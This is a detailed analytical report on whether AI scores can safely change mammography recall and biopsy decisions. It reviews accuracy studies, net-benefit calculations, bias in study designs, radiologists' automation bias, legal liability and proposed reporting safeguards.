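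The calculation leaves out the radiologists' time. Reading all 154,891 of these examinations once took almost 1,700 hours, at the study's mean of 39 seconds each. Whether a programme should leave them unread depends on what its radiologists would do instead. If they spent the time on overdue work-ups or on reading suspicious mammograms more carefully, they might find more than 20 cancers sooner. If the programme employed fewer radiologists, patients would still be harmed by the missed cancers, and their only benefit would be the avoided recalls and biopsies.

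## Can AI scores safely change who has a biopsy?

About three quarters of breast biopsies in the United States show no cancer. An AI score that identified these cases beforehand would let those patients avoid a biopsy, but acting on it would mean overruling a radiologist who has finished the work-up and judged the finding suspicious. Waiting is reasonable under the BI-RADS limit only if no more than about 2% of the findings left without biopsy are cancer.

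### Why screening accuracy does not carry over

Software can reach high specificity at screening largely by giving low scores to easy cases, which never go to biopsy. The benign findings that do go to biopsy already looked suspicious to a radiologist, and the software often gives them high scores too.

*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) shows how large the difference can be. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York looked up the Transpara 1.7.1 scores of findings on screening tomosynthesis that later went to stereotactic biopsy, in which X-ray images guide the needle. They compared their results with those of Chen and colleagues, who used the same version and cut-off on 4,824 screening examinations.

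| | All screening examinations | Findings sent for biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.2% | 94.9% |
| Specificity | 68.5% | 24.4% |
| Negative predictive value (share of negative results without cancer) | 99.8% | 95.5% |

Transpara gave low scores to two thirds of the cancer-free screening examinations but to only a quarter of the benign findings sent for biopsy. Cancer was also far more common among the biopsied findings, at 18%, which lowered the negative predictive value.

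The mix of findings was also unusual, with calcifications making up about three quarters, because the hospital prefers ultrasound guidance for anything that ultrasound can show. The study included only ten masses, so it provides little evidence about how a low score should affect the decision to biopsy a mass.

### Cancers among the low scores

The Mount Sinai analysis covers 211 findings, 39 of them cancer. ScreenPoint labels a finding low risk up to a score of 42, intermediate from 43 to 74, and elevated at 75 or above.

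| Transpara label | Findings | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44 | 2 | 4.5% |
| Intermediate | 117 | 17 | 14.5% |
| Elevated | 50 | 20 | 40% |

If doctors had biopsied only the intermediate and elevated findings, they would have avoided 42 benign biopsies and missed two cancers. The Mount Sinai researchers suggest that radiologists could put punctate calcifications with a low score in category 3 "with high confidence". But 4.5% of all the low-score findings were cancer, which is more than twice the limit for category 3. The rate for punctate calcifications alone may be lower, but the paper does not give it.

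The low-risk group also included a third malignancy, a lymphoma that the researchers excluded from the analysis. Their counts show that it had scored low, because there were 45 low-risk findings with it and 44 without. Including it raises the malignancy rate to 3 in 45, or 6.7%. Excluding it is fair when testing software designed to find breast cancer, but the patient still needed the diagnosis.

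A newer version of Transpara, 2.1.0, gave one of the two missed cancers an intermediate score of 48. That is encouraging, but a version that scored every finding slightly higher would also have caught that cancer, and would have avoided fewer biopsies of benign findings.

### Net benefit: is the trade worthwhile?

Whether 42 avoided biopsies are worth two delayed diagnoses depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than a benign biopsy. Net benefit puts the two on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's net profit, which is income minus expenditure at some exchange rate. For biopsy, the income is cancers found, the expenditure is benign biopsies, and the exchange rate is the odds of the action threshold:

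net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of cancers biopsied, FP is the number of benign findings biopsied, n is the total number of findings, and t is the action threshold. At a threshold of 2%, t/(1 − t) is 1/49, so 49 benign biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer. At 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so nine benign biopsies are enough to offset it.

At the 2% threshold, biopsying all 211 findings has a net benefit of 39/211 − (172/211) × (1/49), or 0.168. The AI rule, under which only findings with intermediate or elevated scores are biopsied, has a net benefit of 37/211 − (130/211) × (1/49), or 0.163.

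| Action threshold | Biopsy all | AI rule | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.168 | 0.163 | Biopsy all |
| 10% | 0.094 | 0.107 | AI rule |

A net benefit of 0.168 is equivalent to finding 16.8 cancers per 100 findings with no benign biopsies. The AI rule loses the equivalent of about half a cancer per 100 findings at the 2% threshold and gains the equivalent of 1.3 at 10%.

The two policies differ only in the 44 low-scoring findings. They are equally good when the two missed cancers balance the 42 avoided benign biopsies. If t is the action threshold, this happens when 2 = 42 × t/(1 − t), so t = 2/44, or 4.5%, which is the cancer rate in the low-scoring group. Any rule that withholds biopsy helps only if the action threshold is above the cancer rate among the findings it spares. The 82-year-old with a personal threshold of 4% should still have a biopsy after a low score, because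 4% is slightly below 4.5%.

Two missed cancers are too few to precisely locate the threshold at which the better strategy changes. The 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate after a low score runs from 0.8% to 16.7%. If the true rate were 0.8%, the AI rule would be better even at a 2% threshold, and if it were 16.7%, biopsy of every finding would be better even at 10%.

Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance should not decide between reasonable options. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus that has been faster on average, even if the difference could be due to chance. That is good advice when a choice cannot wait, but a hospital can keep its present biopsy policy while researchers collect more cases. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals help show when more research is needed.

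### Separate cut-offs for 4A and for 4B and 4C

One cut-off may not suit findings of very different risk. In *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, Han, Yun and colleagues (2025) used Lunit's software to look for separate cut-offs in 194 category 4 findings from a Korean clinic, all with a pathology result. The last row of the table is calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

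| | Category 4A | Categories 4B and 4C |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 76 | 118 |
| Cancers | 17 (22.4%) | 71 (60.2%) |
| AUC | 0.685 | 0.908 |
| Chosen cut-off | 19 | 63 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 71% and 64% | 82% and 92% |
| Cancer rate below the cut-off | 12% (5 of 43) | 23% (13 of 56) |

The software was worst at ranking category 4A findings, the group with the most avoidable benign biopsies. A lower cut-off would not have made a low score safer, because 3 of the 25 category 4A findings that scored below 8 were cancer, again 12%.

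Han and colleagues also examined cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, using a score of 35 as the cutoff. Among 4A findings that scored 35 or more, 7 of 16 (43.8%) were cancer. These patients needed a biopsy anyway, but a high score could be a reason to do it sooner or to question a benign result.

Among 4B and 4C findings that scored below 35, 8 of 41 (19.5%) were cancer, compared with 60.2% of all 4B and 4C findings. The score was informative, but a low score did not make biopsy unnecessary. Skipping biopsy for these 41 findings would have avoided 33 benign biopsies and delayed eight cancer diagnoses. That is about four benign biopsies avoided per delayed diagnosis, whereas a 2% threshold requires 49. Most of the 41 findings were amorphous calcifications, some mixed with punctate ones. The average score was 13.4 for the cancers and 10.9 for the benign findings, so a different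 cut-off would have done little to separate them.

The method of choosing the cut-offs is also unsuitable for biopsy decisions, because it weighs cancers against benign biopsies in a way that hardly any doctor or patient would accept. Han and colleagues maximised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is mathematically the same as maximising net benefit with the action threshold set to the share of cancers in the data. That share is 22% for 4A, so finding one cancer counts as much as avoiding about 3.5 benign biopsies. For 4B and 4C it is 60%, so finding a cancer counts for less than avoiding a benign biopsy.

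Han and colleagues then measured accuracy on the same 194 findings, which makes any cut-off look better than it is. For example, a cut-off set just below the lowest-scoring of the 17 cancers in category 4A would have 100% sensitivity in those data. But the next cancer from the same population has a 1 in 18 chance of scoring lower than all 17, so the expected sensitivity is about 94%. If scores are shifted at a new clinic, as Kelly and colleagues found in London, that adds further error. Researchers can avoid the first problem by fixing the cut-off on one group of patients and testing it on another.

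### Models that move findings up or down

Tan and colleagues tested a model that could upgrade or downgrade findings. Its downgrades were unsafe because 31% of the BI-RADS 4B and 4C breasts it called benign had cancer.

The upward moves look better, because three in four were correct. In categories 3 and 4A, the model called 126 of 233 cancers malignant, along with 41 of 1,120 benign breasts. However, 150 of the 233 cancers were in category 4A, where BI-RADS already recommends biopsy, so at most 83 patients could have gained a biopsy because of the model.

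Most of the patients came from hospitals that treat people with symptoms, where cancer is common. If the model did equally well on ordinary category 3 findings, of which about 1% are cancer, it would flag about 5 cancers and 37 benign findings in every 1,000. Roughly 13% of the flagged findings would be cancer, which would still justify biopsy at a 2% threshold. Adding biopsies in category 3 may therefore be a more promising use of AI than removing them in category 4. But the calculation uses rates for categories 3 and 4A combined, and the model may do less well on category 3 alone.

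Most developers have tried to reduce the number of biopsies. In *Explainable Multimodal AI Approach to Reduce Unnecessary Breast Biopsies*, Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined mammograms with the text of radiologists' reports for 1,632 Mexican patients in BI-RADS categories 4 and 5. The table shows the share of benign findings that each version of their model would have spared a biopsy.

| Sensitivity | Images only | Report only | Images and report |
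|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 12% | 11% |
| 99% | 3% | 15% | 18% |
| 95% | 11% | 24% | 36% |
| 90% | 25% | 37% | 40% |

The reports, which include the BI-RADS category, were more useful than the images. When the model had to catch every cancer, adding the images to the report did not help.

Hussain and colleagues emphasise that the combined model could avoid up to 40% of unnecessary biopsies while detecting 90% of cancers. If a quarter of 1,000 findings were cancer, as in American biopsies generally, the model would avoid about 300 benign biopsies and miss 25 cancers, or 12 benign biopsies avoided for each cancer missed. At 99% sensitivity, the ratio would be about 53 to one, which just satisfies the 2% threshold. But the test set had only about 326 patients, so the difference between 99% and 100% sensitivity is one or two cancers. The round sensitivities also suggest that the researchers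 chose the cut-offs using the test patients' results.

High sensitivity alone does not show that an AI score can safely change who has a biopsy. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, a review, describes an American and Israeli model that could avoid 13% of unnecessary biopsies while missing 1.3% of cancers. If a quarter of the findings were cancer, the model would avoid 30 benign biopsies for each cancer it missed, and 3.2% of the findings spared a biopsy would be cancer.

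Yang, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Reducing unnecessary biopsies of BI-RADS 4 lesions* that their model could cut unnecessary biopsies by 40.6% among 557 findings in Shenzhen. Of the 281 findings the model classified as benign, 48 (17%) were cancers or high-risk lesions, which can develop into cancer.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of an interpretable mammography-based model*, are more cautious. Their formula, which combines the BI-RADS subcategory with measurements of a finding's outline and texture, ranked 441 category 4 findings better than the subcategory alone (AUC 0.84 against 0.77). They propose using it only to decide whose biopsy should come first, and state that it "did not establish a safe biopsy-withholding strategy". The published formula cannot identify findings below the 2% limit, because even a 4A finding with a perfectly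 smooth outline and no measurable contrast gets a predicted risk of 3.1%. Of the 140 findings with a predicted risk under 20%, 14 were cancer.

### iBRISK and the case for withholding biopsy

The best evidence that a model can identify very low-risk findings within category 4 comes from iBRISK, a risk calculator developed at Houston Methodist Hospital. A doctor enters 20 facts, including the patient's age, menopausal status and family history, and the radiologist's description of the mammogram. The calculator does not read the images itself. *A Deep Learning Decision Support Tool to Improve Risk Stratification* (Ezeana, He and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 4,209 patients from three Texas institutions, using cut-offs based on the training data.

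| iBRISK group | Patients | Cancers | Share with cancer | Benign biopsies per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (score below 0.4) | 1,228 | 2 | 0.16% | 613 |
| Moderate (0.4 to 0.55) | 1,788 | 118 | 6.6% | 14 |
| High (above 0.55) | 1,193 | 1,025 | 85.9% | 0.2 |

The case for waiting is strong in the low group, which includes 29% of the patients. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.6%, is well below the 2% limit. Performing a biopsy on every category 4 finding would mean more than 600 benign biopsies in this group to find one cancer.

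Ezeana and colleagues go further and suggest that iBRISK could safely avoid biopsies in up to half of the patients in the low and moderate groups. Their data do not support extending the rule to the whole moderate group, where doctors would avoid only 14 benign biopsies for each cancer they missed. The table also shows why the score needs a tested cut-off. The developers describe the score as a probability of malignancy from 0 to 1, but patients who scored between 0.4 and 0.55 had a cancer rate of 6.6%.

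The low group may not be as safe elsewhere. More than half of the test patients came from the hospital system that developed iBRISK. The researchers could use only 54% to 67% of each institution's original patients, mainly because they needed complete records. One of the 20 facts is the patient's insurance, whose relation to cancer could easily differ in another state or country. Radiologists who describe the same calcifications differently would also get different scores.

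### Patients missing from the studies

Nearly all of these studies include only findings with a tissue diagnosis. This can cause selection bias, in which the patients studied differ from those the rule would apply to. In Han and colleagues' data, 22% of 4A findings were cancer, compared with 7.6% in the US database. Where cancer is rarer, a finding with a low score is less likely to be cancer. If their 4A cut-off had the same sensitivity and specificity in the US database, 3.6% of the findings below it would be cancer, down from 12% but still above the limit.

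Verification bias arises when doctors are more likely to check the outcome of findings that look suspicious. Han and colleagues excluded patients who had follow-up without a biopsy, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the cancer rate in category 4A. Many of the missing findings were probably benign with low scores. Of the 43 findings that scored below the 4A cut-off, 5 were cancer. Lowering that rate to 2% would take another 207 benign findings below the cut-off, which is more than the 194 findings in the whole study.

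Verification bias can also make software look more sensitive than it is. Suppose it flags 95 of 100 cancers among biopsied findings, but only 2 of another 10 cancers that radiologists dismissed. Its true sensitivity is 97 of 110, or 88%, but a study of only the biopsied findings would report 95%. This error matters little for a rule that only withholds biopsies radiologists have already recommended, because the 10 dismissed cancers would not be biopsied either way, but it matters a great deal for software meant to find overlooked cancers in category 3.

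Adding patients with imaging follow-up reduces the problem, but follow-up is a weaker check than biopsy. Zhang and colleagues counted 44 findings as benign because they stayed stable for at least two years. A slow-growing cancer could be among them, although excluding all 44 barely changed the AUC.

### Has anyone tested this on real decisions?

The patients in these studies got their usual care, and the researchers worked out afterwards which biopsies the AI would have avoided. A PubMed search in December 2026 found no prospective trial in which an AI result decided whether a patient with a suspicious finding had a biopsy. The search did not cover trial registries, so such a trial may be under way. Ridley reports in *AI may help reduce overdiagnosis of breast cancer* that the developers of iBRISK's forerunner planned prospective studies before its release, but the later test on 4,209 patients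 was again retrospective.

The closest result from routine screening comes from the German PRAIM study, in which Eisemann and colleagues report that 64.5% of biopsies found cancer in the AI group and 59.2% in the comparison group. But the software influenced which women radiologists recalled, and doctors then decided on biopsies in the usual way. The groups were also not randomised.

*Reducing Benign Breast Biopsies in Women Aged 35 Years or Younger* (Sharma, Baldwin and Hendry, 2026) comes closer to a usable rule, though for ultrasound. It covers 151 biopsied lesions, five of them cancer, in young women at a hospital in Leeds. The rule would withhold biopsy if the clinician rated the lesion benign or indeterminate and the Koios software put it in BI-RADS category 2. None of the 87 lesions that met both conditions was cancer. A random selection of 87 lesions would have had only about a 1%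 chance of including no cancers, so the rule did select safer lesions. The paper does not show whether the clinicians' ratings alone would have done as well.

Zero cancers in 87 lesions is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.2%. Lowering that upper limit to 2% would take about 180 lesions with no cancers. Studies using other imaging tests have the same problem. In *Re-stratification of BI-RADS 3/4A breast lesions based on dynamic contrast-enhanced MRI*, an MRI-based rule moved 91 findings from category 4A to follow-up, and one was cancer. That rate of 1.1% is below 2%, but its upper limit is about 6%. *A nomogram based on conventional ultrasound and elastography* moves a 4A lesion to category 3 only if its predicted risk is 2% or less. One of the 48 lesions it moved was cancer, and 41 of the 48 came from the data used to build the model.

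A convincing trial would need to be much larger. If the true cancer rate after a low score were 1%, researchers would need about 800 low-scoring findings to show that it was below 2%. About one in five findings at Mount Sinai scored low, so the trial would need nearly 4,000 patients whose radiologists had recommended biopsy. Sharma and colleagues propose scheduled follow-up and links to cancer registries, which would catch cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. Researchers would also need to record the stage of each cancer diagnosed after a delay, because the 2% limit depends on how much waiting harms the patient.

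## What do radiologists need with a score, and how does it affect their decisions?

As long as radiologists make the final decision on recall and biopsy, an AI score can help or harm a patient only by changing what the radiologist does. Radiologists mostly agree on what should come with a score. Fewer experiments have tested whether those additions improve decisions, and their results are mixed.

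### What radiologists ask for

In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), Goh, Ng and colleagues surveyed 17 radiologists in Singapore who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI, and interviewed ten radiologists. Survey respondents ranked heat maps, which colour the suspicious parts of an image, as the most useful feature. In the interviews, one radiologist complained that the software marked things that had no matching abnormality on the other view. Others said it could not compare the images with earlier ones, and that it mistook the effects of surgery and radiotherapy for cancer. Another felt "obliged to investigate more" when the software flagged a mammogram that had looked normal. Only 7 of the 17 survey respondents thought AI reduced their workload.

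They also cared who had tested the software. Their confidence averaged 9.3 out of 10 if the test used local patients, but 5.8 if the evidence was the vendor's own analysis. This preference is sensible because a cut-off that works in one clinic can fail in another.

American radiologists have similar complaints. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of the Society of Breast Imaging, to which 162 members (7%) replied. Respondents most often chose calcifications as the finding that AI detects best (62%), but 69% named benign calcifications as a leading source of false positives, and 76% named surgical scars. When AI marks a group of calcifications, the radiologist therefore still has to work out whether they are benign.

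In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 46 radiologists and trainees in several specialties what would make an AI model explainable. The answers suggest that experience affects what people want. Among senior radiologists, 86% chose standard reporting systems such as BI-RADS, but no trainee did. Only about 14 senior radiologists took part, so the exact figure means little, but the difference between the groups is large. Both groups wanted the model to rely on relevant image features and to provide heat maps.

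These answers may not predict what radiologists would accept in practice. In the same survey, 42 of the 46 said they could not trust a model without an explanation, yet most also said an unexplained model could have a place in their work if it performed as well as a radiologist.

Radiologists can also expect too much of AI. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports on a survey of 215 American breast radiologists. Among those who did not use AI, 36.4% expected it to reduce biopsies, but only 9.1% of users said it had. For recalls, the figures were 59.3% and 34.7%. The survey recorded impressions rather than counts of biopsies and recalls, but its results are consistent with the lack of evidence that AI scores can safely prevent biopsies.

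Clinicians may also like an explanation without making better decisions with it. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of lung cancer scans, all three kinds of explanation made ten radiologists more willing to adopt an AI system. But in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer cases and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

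### Which additions could change a decision?

Marks on both views help a radiologist decide whether to recall the patient, because an apparent lesion on one view may be only overlapping tissue. For example, in a case from *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, the software marked a 15 mm cancer on both views, and the number of radiologists who would have recalled the patient rose from 8 of 18 without AI to 15 of 18 with it. The cancer scored 76 on one view and 39 on the other, so the position of the marks was more consistent than the scores.

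The type of finding determines the next test, such as magnified views for calcifications. Descriptors would also let the radiologist catch some of the software's errors, for example if it described plainly round calcifications as fine and linear. However, AI-generated descriptions are still often wrong, so a clinic would need to test them before relying on them.

A change since earlier examinations can move a patient from routine screening to biopsy, for example when a dense area is new. According to DenseBreast-info, only some AI tools compare mammograms with earlier ones. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported in May that the FDA had cleared a version of Lunit's tomosynthesis software that compares up to two earlier studies. The output should include the dates of those studies, because three years without change is more reassuring than six months.

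After the work-up, a probability could help the radiologist choose between biopsy and follow-up, provided the output also gives the population it applies to and the margin of error. An estimate of 3% with a range of 2.5% to 3.5% supports biopsy under the usual 2% threshold. If the range were 0.5% to 8%, the radiologist would have little reason to abandon an assessment based on the images.

Radiologists also need to know the threshold for showing a mark, because it determines how much reassurance they can take from an unmarked image. The new Lunit version lets a clinic choose among several operating thresholds. A radiologist who works at two clinics could therefore see a mark at one and no mark at the other for the same mammogram.

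Any suggested next step has to be one the radiologist can take. Dutch screening uses BI-RADS categories 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not 3 (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). If software suggested category 3, a Dutch screening radiologist would still have to decide whether to recall the patient or send her back to routine screening.

A warning that an image is unlike those used to test the software could lead the radiologist to set the score aside. Surgical scars are an obvious case for this warning because radiologists often report false positives there. The probability cannot serve as the warning because a model may give a very high or very low probability for an image it cannot interpret properly.

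### False category suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

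| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | False suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 11 radiologists in the inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could mean an unnecessary follow-up visit or biopsy.

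The very large fall in accuracy overstates the harm from false suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without one. They would probably have scored below 80%, since radiologists often disagree about categories, but above the figures for false suggestions. The fall in the table therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from false ones. It is still strong evidence that a suggested category influences even experienced radiologists.

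In an RSNA article, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these. Humpherys and Jones point out that the experiment did not compare categories with probabilities, so it cannot show whether a number would have misled radiologists less.

### Marks, and what happens when one is missing

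In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 screening examinations, half of them with cancer. The radiologists read the examinations with and without software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
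| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Share of the breast looked at directly | 11.1% | 9.5% |

The radiologists ranked examinations better with AI, but the differences in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance. With AI, they spent longer on the lesion and looked at less of the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. That is true if the software has marked the cancer, but radiologists could miss a cancer that is somewhere else.

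In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested that danger with ten readers from the British screening programme. The readers interpreted 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which marked regions that scored 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed. For those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a correct mark as evidence that there was no cancer.

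Whether the marks do more good than harm depends on how many cancers the software misses. Suppose it misses 18 of every 100, about the rate in Lunit's 2026 FDA test. If readers found 39% of those 18 instead of 71%, they would find about six fewer cancers, and would need to find about six more of the other 82 to offset this. In the study of 12 radiologists, sensitivity rose by 5.5 percentage points across all cancers, which suggests that the gains can outweigh the losses. But a patient whose cancer the software missed may be worse off than if her radiologist had not used it.

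Wrong marks harmed readers' performance less than missing marks did. Among 14 cancer-free cases that the software had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram where the marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when reading it alone, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, but they had also seen every case before, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

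The researchers advise developers to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers without adding marks, because cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but produces more marks, so meeting both goals would require software that is better at distinguishing cancer from normal tissue.

### Do numbers or explanations protect against errors?

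No experiment described here gave radiologists the same mammograms with a number, a category, a mark and an explanation to see which led to the best decisions. The closest is Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. One part of this study compared three displays:

- a suggested BI-RADS category alone
- the category with a heat map
- the category with a heat map and details such as the shape and margin of the finding

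In a second part, all the radiologists saw the full explanation, but some first watched a video about AI's strengths, weaknesses, or both. In total, 92 radiologists each read 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 suggested categories (one per breast) were wrong. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever explanation or video they had seen.

The groups averaged only 13 radiologists, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The heat maps were also artificial, drawn by a senior radiologist over the areas most likely to look abnormal, which may have made false suggestions more believable. Real heat maps sometimes show that a model has relied on the wrong part of the image. This could explain why AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a better result from an experiment with manipulated cases. Heat maps reduced automation bias among junior radiologists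 from 41.7% to 20.0% of those cases.

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 category 4 masses as benign or malignant. Their accuracy was 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with a heat map, and 77.8% with the heat map plus the model's answer and its certainty as a percentage. The gain is small, and because the radiologists received the answer and the percentage together, it is unclear which of them helped.

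The radiologists said that a certainty of 70% to 80%, with a plausible heat map, could change their minds. This is worrying when the model classifies a mass as benign, because 80% certainty, if calibrated, still leaves a 20% chance of cancer. That is ten times the 2% limit for category 3. Most doctors would recommend a biopsy if they were shown "20% chance of cancer", but "80% certain: benign" sounds reassuring. A display should therefore always give the probability of cancer, even when the model classifies the mass as benign.

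Two other experiments suggest that numbers affect what clinicians think more than what they do. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, participants trusted the AI less when it showed low confidence, which is reasonable if the confidence is reliable. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a study of lung nodules, radiologists revised their estimated probability of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI result, but changed their follow-up advice in only 12. The type of AI output made no significant difference. Some revisions should not change the advice, because the new probability does not cross an action threshold.

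### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

A radiologist who wrongly overrules the software may have to defend that decision in court. Researchers from Brown University and other institutions asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge hypothetical lawsuits over missed abnormalities. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed.

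| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A later experiment by the same group, with 282 participants, tested the order of reading in a similar case. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants judged that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure fell to 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI result. Reading the images unaided first may therefore offer some legal protection, and it lets the radiologist form an independent opinion. MASAI's radiologists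 already read examinations with scores of 8 to 10 unaided first.

These cases involved a brain scan rather than a mammogram, and reading a short scenario is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it encourages radiologists to recall patients whenever the software flags something. The researcher Grayson Baird warns that these recalls expose patients to anxiety and extra tests.

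Mammography software would create many such disagreements. At its default cut-off, Lunit's 2026 version would flag about 1,884 of the 10,000 people in the invented screening population, while radiologists recalled 1,000. Even if the software flagged everyone they recalled, the radiologists would have overruled it for 884 people. At most ten of those people would have cancer, because the radiologists missed only ten cancers. A jury that heard about only one of those ten would be misled about how often overruling the software means missing a cancer. This legal risk is a good reason to record the threshold and its false-positive rate with each score.

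### Six proposed safeguards

Humpherys and Jones propose six "guardrails" for medical AI whose output feeds into a later decision. The table applies them to mammography.

| Safeguard | Application to mammography |
|---|---|
| State what the numbers mean | Make clear whether "70%" is the chance of category 3 or the chance of cancer, and for which patients and period |
| Choose models for their probabilities | Do not pick a model only because its top category most often matches the radiologist's |
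| Check the final risk against outcomes | Compare predicted cancer risks with pathology and follow-up in new patients |
| Pass on a summary that suits the decision | Give the cancer risk or the probability of every category, along with the software version |
| Count conflicts between label and risk | Report how often the most likely category is 3 but the cancer risk is above 2% |
| Test users, and test again after changes | Check what radiologists understand and decide, not which display they prefer |

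As a fourth safeguard, Humpherys and Jones want software that omits categories to report their total probability. Without that total, a display with room for only two categories can easily understate a patient's risk. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to category 3, 20% to category 4A and 10% to higher categories. With cancer rates of 1% and 6%, the first two contribute 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points to the patient's risk. If the software dropped the other 10% and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%, the risk would appear to be 2.1%. But if the cancer rate in the higher categories is between 22% and 95%, the true risk is between 4.1% and 11.4%.

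The third safeguard includes measuring the cancer rate among findings that the software labels category 3, which can differ from the rate among findings that radiologists put there. Suppose the software labels 1,000 findings category 3, and radiologists would put 900 of them in category 3 and 100 in 4A. At the same cancer rates of 1% and 6%, the first group would include 9 cancers and the second 6. The rate for the software's category 3 would then be 1.5%, not 1%.

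Humpherys and Jones describe these safeguards as proposals and "not FDA requirements", and support them with mathematics and hypothetical examples rather than a trial. They accept that only reader studies and prospective studies can show whether doctors decide better with probabilities. The fifth safeguard is the easiest to start with because it needs no outcome data, but it shows only how often the label and the risk conflict, not which is right. The sixth is probably the most important, since the reader experiments give little reason to assume that a more informative display leads to better decisions.

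### From "3%" to a usable record

Suppose the software returns "3%" for a woman's screening mammogram. The radiologist cannot tell whether the number refers to one finding or the whole examination, whether it means cancer now or within five years, or whether the software used her earlier mammograms. A clinic that matched it to the BI-RADS ranges would put her in category 4A and recommend a biopsy.

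The next table shows an invented record that gives the same 3% with the missing information.

| Item | Record | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One group of calcifications in the upper outer left breast, marked on both views | Where to look, and what the 3% refers to |
| Description | Eight specks within 7 mm; shape unclear on standard views | She needs magnified views |
| Change | Four specks two years ago | Category 3 would not normally apply, even if the specks are round |
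| Probability | 3% chance that this group is cancer now; 18 of 600 similar groups at screening proved to be cancer (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 4.7%) | The estimate is too imprecise to show that the risk is above 2% |
| Threshold | The software marks any group with a risk of 1% or more | The mark is not a recommendation for biopsy |
| Next step | Recall for magnified views (category 0) | She should not wait six months or go straight to biopsy |
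| Limits | No scar or implant; tested on this type of machine; personal and family history not used | The estimate applies to these images, but the radiologist has to consider her history |

The radiologist checks that the specks are real, agrees that their shape is unclear, and recalls the patient. Of 1,000 patients with this record, 30 would have cancer. The magnified views might divide the 1,000 patients as follows.

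| Magnified views | Patients | With cancer | Risk | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering in tiny cysts | 500 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| Round specks, more than before | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4A |
| Amorphous specks | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4B |

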